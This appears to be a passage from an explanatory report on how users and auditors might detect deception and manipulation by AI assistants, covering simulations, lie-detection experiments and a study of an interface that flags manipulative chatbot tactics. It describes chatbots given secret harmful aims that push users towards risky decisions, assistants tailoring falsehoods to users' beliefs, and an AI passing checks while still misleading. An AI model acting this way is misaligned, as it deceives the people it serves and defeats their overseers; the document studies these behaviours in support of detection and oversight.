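In their 2024 simulations, Alon and colleagues traced paranoia to reasoning too deeply. A receiver at depth 2 allows for a clever sender posing as random, so it took about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, while a receiver at depth 0 took two. The depth-2 receiver did even worse against simple threshold senders. It expected only clever or random senders, so it mistook the threshold senders for random ones and accepted their low offers. Because it never refused, it never learned that refusing would have brought better offers.

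Both explanations come from simulations, not studies of patients. If they are right, a user with an over-sensitive alarm should tolerate more oddness before she acts, while one who reasons too deeply should test whether a simpler explanation fits, for instance by objecting to an answer and seeing how the assistant responds.

### How well people detect deception

Real people can consider the possibility of a lie, unlike the simulated receiver at depth 0. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) models how they might do this. A sender sees a number and reports either that number or a different one to a receiver, who accepts the report or calls it a lie. Higher reports earn the sender more if the receiver accepts them. The receiver loses by believing a lie or by making a false accusation.

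The receiver has to combine how common each number is with how often a sender would falsely claim it. Suppose the true number is 9 in 2% of rounds, and senders claim 9 in a tenth of the other rounds. The chance that a claim of 9 is true is then:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 17%

If the number is 5 in 20% of rounds and senders falsely claim it equally often, a claim of 5 is true 71% of the time. A sensible liar therefore claims a number that is profitable but plausible.

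In the first experiment, people took into account the other player's goals and how common each number was, both when choosing a lie and when deciding whether to call one out. In the second, senders fitted their lies to how common the receiver believed each number was, even when they knew the receiver was wrong. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject is vulnerable to this kind of lie, because she doesn't know which answers are plausible and an assistant that knew what she believed could choose a falsehood to match.

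Planning a deception may come more easily to people than seeing through one. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues showed 100 people floor plans of shared flats and asked them to draw a route from a bedroom to the fridge and back. Half played someone fetching a snack, and the others played someone stealing a flatmate's. The thieves knew they would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back. They drew return routes about two squares longer, often wandering around the kitchen so that the crumbs might point to someone else.

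Another 100 people played detective, judging from the crumbs which of two flatmates had taken the snack. Those who knew that the thief wanted to avoid blame gave answers about ten points closer to "uncertain", on a scale that ran 50 points either way. A model that reasoned about the thief's plan predicted this caution, but a simple rule based on four distances, such as how far the crumbs were from each flatmate, fitted these detectives' answers better. They may have become more cautious without working out what a clever thief would do.

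Caution was reasonable, because a clever thief's crumbs are weaker evidence of who took the snack. The experiment measured how sure the detectives were, not how often they were right. But both groups of researchers cite earlier work in which people detected lies at little better than chance. One likely reason, according to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, is that people assume by default that others are telling the truth.

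### What a user lacks and an auditor could supply

A person using an AI assistant is at a disadvantage compared with the simulated receiver, which had an exact model of how each kind of harmless sender behaves and feedback on its earnings after every round. The user has only a vague idea of how an honest assistant would behave, and she may never learn that an answer was wrong.

She would also need a lot of evidence. Suppose an assistant reports 90% confidence in each answer, but only 80% are right. To have an 80% chance of noticing this, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest assistant, she would have to check about 70 answers, which few people would do.

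An outside auditor could instead check one answer from each of a thousand users. Overall figures can miss manipulation aimed at a few users, as standard tests did in the therapy simulations. The auditor would therefore also have to compare groups of users, or ask the same question from accounts with different histories and see whether the assistant sounds more certain with people who rarely check its answers.

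A single user's threat to leave is also weaker. She may depend on the assistant for her work, and it may hold years of her notes, while the developer loses little if she leaves. Her threat can deter the assistant only if losing users lowers its own score. A regulator or a large customer could threaten to suspend the product, which would be more serious.

Alon and colleagues suggest a similar check for language models. A separate program would compare a model's output with what is expected in that context, and the provider could block people who used the model to manipulate others. An AI might learn to pass such checks while still misleading people, as the simulated sender did. But that sender knew exactly how the checks worked, and an auditor can keep some of its tests secret.

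### An interface that points out manipulation

A user could also get help during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, tested an interface that shows people when a chatbot is using a manipulative tactic. Users then don't have to infer the manipulation themselves, and they get a hypothesis they might not have considered.

The researchers analysed data from 488 people in the United States, who each discussed an everyday question with a chatbot that had a secret, harmful aim. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. All participants had to send at least seven messages. For 238 of them, a notice appeared after the chatbot's third reply, warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking the reply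 highlighted the manipulative phrase and displayed an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve. The other 250 people saw an ordinary chat window.

On a 100-point scale, people without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting. Those with the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0, and thought its advice was more biased. They were less willing to follow the advice too, but this difference was smaller than the difference in trust in the chatbot's intentions.

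Most of them did not confront the chatbot. In 40.5% of their messages, they carried on without resisting. They disputed what it said in 28.4% and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

The interface worked partly because it had information that a real one wouldn't have. The chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface took its tags straight from that plan. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels agreed with those of two human readers barely more than chance would predict. The readers agreed only moderately with each other. A developer might be able to read its own model's plans, but an outside company offering such a tool would first need a reliable way to identify tactics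 from the text alone.

Every chatbot in the study was manipulative, so the study didn't test how false warnings would affect people's use of an honest one. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups by the end, after the researchers had revealed the deception to everyone. The seven-message minimum also prevented people from responding to a warning in the most obvious way, by closing the chat.
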